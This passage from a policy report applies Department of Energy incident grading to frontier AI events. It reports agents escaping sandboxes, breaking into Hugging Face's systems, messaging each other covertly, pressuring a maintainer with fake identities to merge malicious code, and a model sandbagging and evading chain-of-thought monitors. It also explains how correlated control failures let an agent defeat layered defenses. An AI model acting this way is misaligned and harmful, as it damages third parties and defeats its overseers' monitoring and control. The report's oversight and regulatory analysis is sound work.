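A regulator could ask for regular totals of harmless events and full reports only on the worst cases. The EU code already accepts aggregate data on near misses and lets developers combine similar serious incidents in one report. In its draft on Article 73, the European Commission defends a narrower reporting duty as a way to avoid reports that need no action from the authorities. The number of separate reports would be a serious concern for AI agents, which can take thousands of actions an hour, many of them slightly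 wrong. If developers had to report every action that could plausibly lead to harm, the important ones would be hard to find.

The case for confidentiality is stronger for near misses than for accidents, because the weakness may still be there. A public report about the failed hospital deletion could show an attacker how to get an agent to try again. California's legislators gave a similar reason for keeping incident reports out of public records, saying that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. These risks are a good reason to delay or edit what the public sees, but a weaker reason to keep the information from a regulator or from another developer whose agents may have the same fault.

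Legal risk may be what most discourages companies from reporting near misses. The EU code states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, but it doesn't say the same about near misses. In California, a company that voluntarily reports a week without a monitor may be giving the attorney general evidence that it broke its own framework, and SB 53 doesn't reduce penalties for companies that report voluntarily. A company that says nothing breaks no reporting rule. DOE contractors also risk a penalty when they report some near misses, but they have a duty to report them.

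## Applying DOE-style grading to frontier AI events

DOE wrote its criteria for laboratories and nuclear sites, and its order excludes most security events, so any DOE grade for an AI agent's behavior is hypothetical. The grades below are original to this report, and neither DOE nor any of the organizations involved assigned them.

Applying DOE's grading to AI events requires some substitutions. A barrier is any control that separates a model's action from harm, such as a filter, a human reviewer or a sandbox (an isolated computing environment where a model's code runs). Something "physically" happens when an agent acts on a real system rather than only planning to. The equivalent of a reportable injury is an agent breaking into, damaging or taking data from someone else's systems. A regulator could reasonably choose a lower threshold, which would change some of the grades.

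### A result posted in public

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that can work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model found a better way to train a small language model for a public competition. It had been told to post results only to Slack, but it followed the competition's rules, which required participants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then made the post. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

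The instruction and the sandbox both failed as barriers. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but several competitors had already used the result in their own entries. The post was harmless mainly because the task's result happened to be harmless. OpenAI's account gives no sign that a control checked what the model was sending out, so confidential code might have left the same way.

That makes it a near miss, though not a clear one. A stricter reader could call it a management concern, arguing that the model was only going to post its result, so no serious harm was close. Both labels are Informational under the 2017 order. Under the 2011 order, a manager would have had to weigh what could have happened. Category 2 seems defensible because other agents might have used the same hole, but so does Category 3, because few people had access to the model.

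Luck played a clearer role in the outcome of another of the model's actions. OpenAI later replayed some earlier tasks to test new safeguards. The safeguards missed one case, in which the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on the machine it was using. The command timed out and did nothing. OpenAI judged this low in severity, and the damage would probably have stayed on one machine. DOE's near-miss criterion would exclude it, because the criterion covers only events where luck prevented harm serious enough to report.

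### Nineteen actions and one maintainer

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

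AISI had deliberately removed some barriers to measure what the models could do at their most capable. It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Its general security monitoring detected odd traffic on July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the behavior had begun on July 25, and AISI had no monitor for watching the evaluation as it ran. The judgment of a stranger who had no part in the test was the barrier that stopped the malicious code.

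DOE counts supervision as a barrier, even if the site doesn't provide it. The attempt on the software project isn't a near miss under the 2017 order because a reviewer stopped it. AISI could report it only as a management concern or as a matter likely to worry the public, both of which are Informational. Some of the agent's other actions might qualify as near misses. For example, it sent harmful files to real people, and a recipient may have escaped harm only by luck, because they never got around to opening one.

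The 2011 order would have treated the attempt differently, because it counted an event as a near miss if no more than one barrier prevented the consequence. The maintainer seems to have been that one barrier. The potential harm would put the attempt in Category 1 or 2, since anyone who installed the software could have run the malicious code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it reported that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

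### A breach that came with warnings

The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is easy to grade because it did harm. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be solving isolated hacking exercises broke into the company's systems to look for answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that they ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. No barrier stopped them in time. Under DOE's general definitions, the breach would be graded High by the 2017 order and probably Category 1 by the 2011 order.

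The earlier warnings are harder to grade and more useful for testing the scheme. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What staff found | Likely 2017 grade |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a software server and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Low if a written analysis relied on the isolation, otherwise Informational |
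| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents using the server as a message board and as a route into the network; on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop | The same |
| July 5 | After the server failed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it | At least Low |

OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it and resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The next day, agents reached the internet again. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

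As with DOE's puddle, the time of discovery depends on which reading applies. Under the wording of DOE's order, discovery happened in late May, when staff became aware of agents getting around their isolation. Under the reading in DOE's training module, discovery might not have happened until somebody understood the significance, which seems not to have happened until the investigation that OpenAI began on July 19. The two readings differ by nearly eight weeks here, compared with minutes or hours for a leaking sprinkler.

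DOE's old rule on recurring problems also applies here. The three findings involved the same server and similar behavior, the trend was getting worse, and together they suggested a growing chance of something serious, so they pass all three steps of EFCOG's worksheet. But the 2011 order required contractors to look for such patterns only once a quarter. A review at the end of June could have caught the first two findings, but one at the end of July would have been too late.

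### A weaker monitor and no event

In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and OpenAI runs automated monitors that check it for signs of deception or sabotage. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In some tests it deliberately underperformed without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the monitors on sabotage tasks.

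Nothing went wrong in the outside world, so this was not a near miss. The grade depends on whether a barrier degraded and how much OpenAI relied on it. The evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade the monitor. A monitor that works in ordinary use but fails when a model tries to evade it has lost some of its effectiveness. DOE's criterion covers equipment that can't perform its intended function, so whether it applies here depends on whether the monitor was meant to catch a model that was trying to evade it.

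OpenAI calls alignment (training the model to behave as intended) the primary lever against misbehavior and monitoring an additional layer. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a comment that such monitoring is "a core part of our misalignment safety". At a DOE nuclear facility, the safety analysis would determine how important the monitoring is. Even an additional layer can be safety-significant equipment if it contributes enough to defense in depth. Its failure when needed would then be graded Low under the 2017 order and Category 3 under the 2011 order. If OpenAI's safety analysis had assumed that the monitors would work as well on Astra as on Sol, that would be an existing gap in the analysis, which DOE now grades Low and once graded Category 2. Without a safety analysis, only the criterion for management concerns could apply.

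OpenAI replies that the model itself improved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior. This result is relevant but may not be independent evidence. If the flags came partly from reading the model's reasoning, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better.

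### Where the two orders disagree

The table compares grades under the Department of Energy's 2011 and 2017 orders. The last column assumes that the organization had an approved list of controls, like the one at a nuclear facility.

| Matter | 2011 order | 2017 order, no list | 2017 order, with a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public GitHub post | Category 2 or 3 | Informational | Low, for a sandbox that failed |
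| AISI's test runs | Category 1 or 2 | Informational | High, if the list required live monitoring |
| Hugging Face breach | Category 1 | High | High |
| Astra's reasoning | Category 2 or 3 | Informational | Low |

Without a list, the 2017 order puts every matter except the actual breach at the lowest level, including one that AISI was treating as a serious incident. The 2011 order separates the matters better, but a company could argue most of the resulting grades down.

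OpenAI paused access to its long-running model and added safeguards before restoring it, and AISI stopped its related evaluations. If senior managers formally ordered these stops and required corrective action before work resumed, criterion 4B(1) would make both the GitHub post and the AISI runs High. So under the current rules, halting work after a close call can raise the event from the lowest level to the highest. That does little harm inside DOE, where High mostly means more paperwork. In an AI scheme with public grades it would discourage pausing, so the scheme should record the pause without letting it raise the grade.

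### Choices for an AI scale

An AI scale should have one code for the kind of event and another for its severity. Under DOE's criticality criteria, an overfilled can of uranium and a fatal chain reaction are both rated High, so only their codes distinguish them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, already uses two separate measures in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, its catalogue of 44 cases. Overreach is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to avoid detection. The GitHub post would score on overreach but perhaps not on deception, since OpenAI doesn't describe any attempt to hide it.

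For weaknesses found before any harm, a scale could count the controls that remain, as DOE does for criticality. It should count them whether or not any have failed, which would close the gap in DOE's rule for processes that had only one control from the start. AISI's tests would fall into the same gap because staff had removed the filters deliberately, so nothing had failed. Instead of counting controls, METR grades each incident in four tiers by the oversight needed to catch or stop it. The tiers range from keeping an agent within its task to overcoming its resistance to an active investigation or shutdown. This measures how strong the defenses would have to be, which is useful when nobody has a full list of them.

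DOE has tried both a fixed grade for near misses and grades that depend on what might have happened. The fixed grade put the falling column at Los Alamos at the lowest level, but contractors who were supposed to judge potential harm in their own systems often graded the actual result instead. The best compromise is probably for the developer to send a short, ungraded notice of every near miss immediately, and for an outsider to grade its potential severity some weeks later. The AISI case would then get a higher grade once investigators knew what the code could have done.

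A catch-all category is more important for AI than for DOE. Nearly a fifth of DOE's recent reports were management concerns, even though DOE has had decades to write specific criteria. AI developers have had much less time, and OpenAI found that agents' behavior doesn't always fit existing safety or security categories. A scheme without a catch-all, like the Office of Nuclear Energy's 2025 order, would miss Astra's reasoning unless someone had anticipated that problem.

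Who assigns the grade matters at least as much as the scale. Most of the contractors that DOE assessed had underrated some of their issues, and local officials rarely noticed. At OpenAI, on-call staff made the June 27 decision about an evaluation run by their own company. OpenAI has since narrowed that discretion. For the most severe alerts from its monitors, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also drawing up triggers that tie each kind of misbehavior to a required response. These resemble DOE's preassigned levels and should make quick decisions more consistent, but OpenAI both writes and applies them. Outside graders have their own difficulties. METR sets the tiers, then has Claude Opus 4.7 score incidents within them, and seven of those incidents come from that model's own system card.

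Finally, somebody has to decide whether the least serious reports go into a shared record. At DOE, program offices can let sites keep Informational reports in local systems. The AI events suggest that this could keep useful warnings from other organizations. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face breach had 898 tasks. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that its task had no solution within the rules. An impossible task is a good example of a latent condition, because it looks like a minor quality problem until a persistent agent is given it. OpenAI published its figures on August 26, about four weeks after AISI stopped its runs. An earlier entry in a shared database might have led AISI to check its prompts, which it now plans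 to do.

### How well the scheme transfers

The most obvious obstacle is that developers may have no approved list of controls, which DOE's more precise grades depend on. But developers are starting to write rules that an inspector could check. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools. A run without the monitor would be like a crew opening a waste drum with the fans off. OpenAI also kept many Astra workloads paused until they could meet its strictest security requirements. These rules still lack outside approval, so a company that writes its own list can drop a control that becomes inconvenient. A regulator could remove this obstacle by approving the lists.

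More fundamentally, one model can defeat several controls at once. Unlike uranium under a mass limit, an agent in a sandbox can spend an hour looking for a way out. If the sandbox stops 99 attempts in 100, an agent that makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through. Controls can also fail together. Suppose a sandbox and a monitor each fail in one attack out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one attack out of 10,000. But if a fifth of the attacks that break the sandbox also disable the monitor, both fail in one out of 500.

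This worry has some basis in practice. During their intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios. The tool still raised the alert that exposed the agents, but they evidently could have reached it. Alignment and chain-of-thought monitoring also share a weakness, because both depend on the model. A model whose training has gone wrong may also hide its reasoning.

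DOE addresses shared causes by crediting only independent controls, and OpenAI's technical report similarly calls for overlapping and independent controls at each stage. A grader could count all controls that rely on the same model, server or password as one. That would help, but nobody can be sure of finding every shared weakness, particularly when agents discover flaws that the engineers didn't know about. The objection therefore still applies to using a high count as reassurance. A low count is still informative, because having only one control left is bad whether or not the count missed a shared cause.

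Agents can also produce far more events than workers do. The Hugging Face intrusion involved about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That is more than twice the number of occurrence reports that all of DOE filed in eight years. But each action doesn't need its own report. AISI found that its 19 actions formed a few connected behaviors, most of them from one agent, and a single report could cover them. For small repeated events, a developer could report a rate. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind the breach and found that agents probed the limits of their environment more often as training went on. A rising rate like that would meet the second step of EFCOG's worksheet.

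AI developers may have an advantage over DOE in measuring how often events occur. DOE learns about a falling pipe only if somebody reports it, while a developer can search complete logs and divide the number of events by the number of runs. The figures would still depend on what the monitors can detect, and models like Astra could make the figures less reliable. The volume of events doesn't justify going without reports, but it does mean they need careful design.

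The blurred line between testing and deployment also complicates grading. Testers provoke bad behavior on purpose, and a scheme that punished every provoked failure would discourage testing. DOE sensibly exempts sites from reporting a live wire that an electrician finds during a planned check, because the check keeps the fault from hurting anyone. That reasoning wouldn't cover the AISI runs, in which agents contacted real people. It also wouldn't clearly cover Astra, because OpenAI found the weakness in tests and then released the model. A workable rule would exempt a failure only if its effects stayed inside the test and the developer fixed it or restricted the model before wider use. This would mostly answer the objection, because calling something an "evaluation" wouldn't determine whether it was exempt.

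Whether an agent knew it was acting in the real world would also matter less. AISI can't yet tell when its agents knew this. The question matters for predicting what a model will do next, but DOE can grade a falling pipe without knowing what a worker was thinking, and a regulator could grade an agent's action the same way.

The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. DOE imposes reporting through its contracts, and a regulator of private AI laboratories has no such contract. Legislators can require reporting by statute, as California and the EU have done for some events, and a government that buys AI services could add reporting terms to its purchase contracts. But a reporting statute alone doesn't place government staff at the laboratories, as DOE does with its Facility Representatives at its sites. These representatives can learn about a problem that the contractor would prefer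 not to report, although the assessors found that they often accept the contractor's view of it.

Voluntary cooperation has produced some information. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Yet participating companies privately shared only two of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, and METR can't rule out much more severe ones that companies missed or didn't disclose. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called on developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, METR thinks this would require access that includes complete transcripts, staff interviews and the ability to run the models involved.

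Authorities already have some power once harm is public. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about the breach. But in late June, before Hugging Face was harmed, an outside official would have had little reason to ask for documents and might never have heard that on-call staff had let the run continue.
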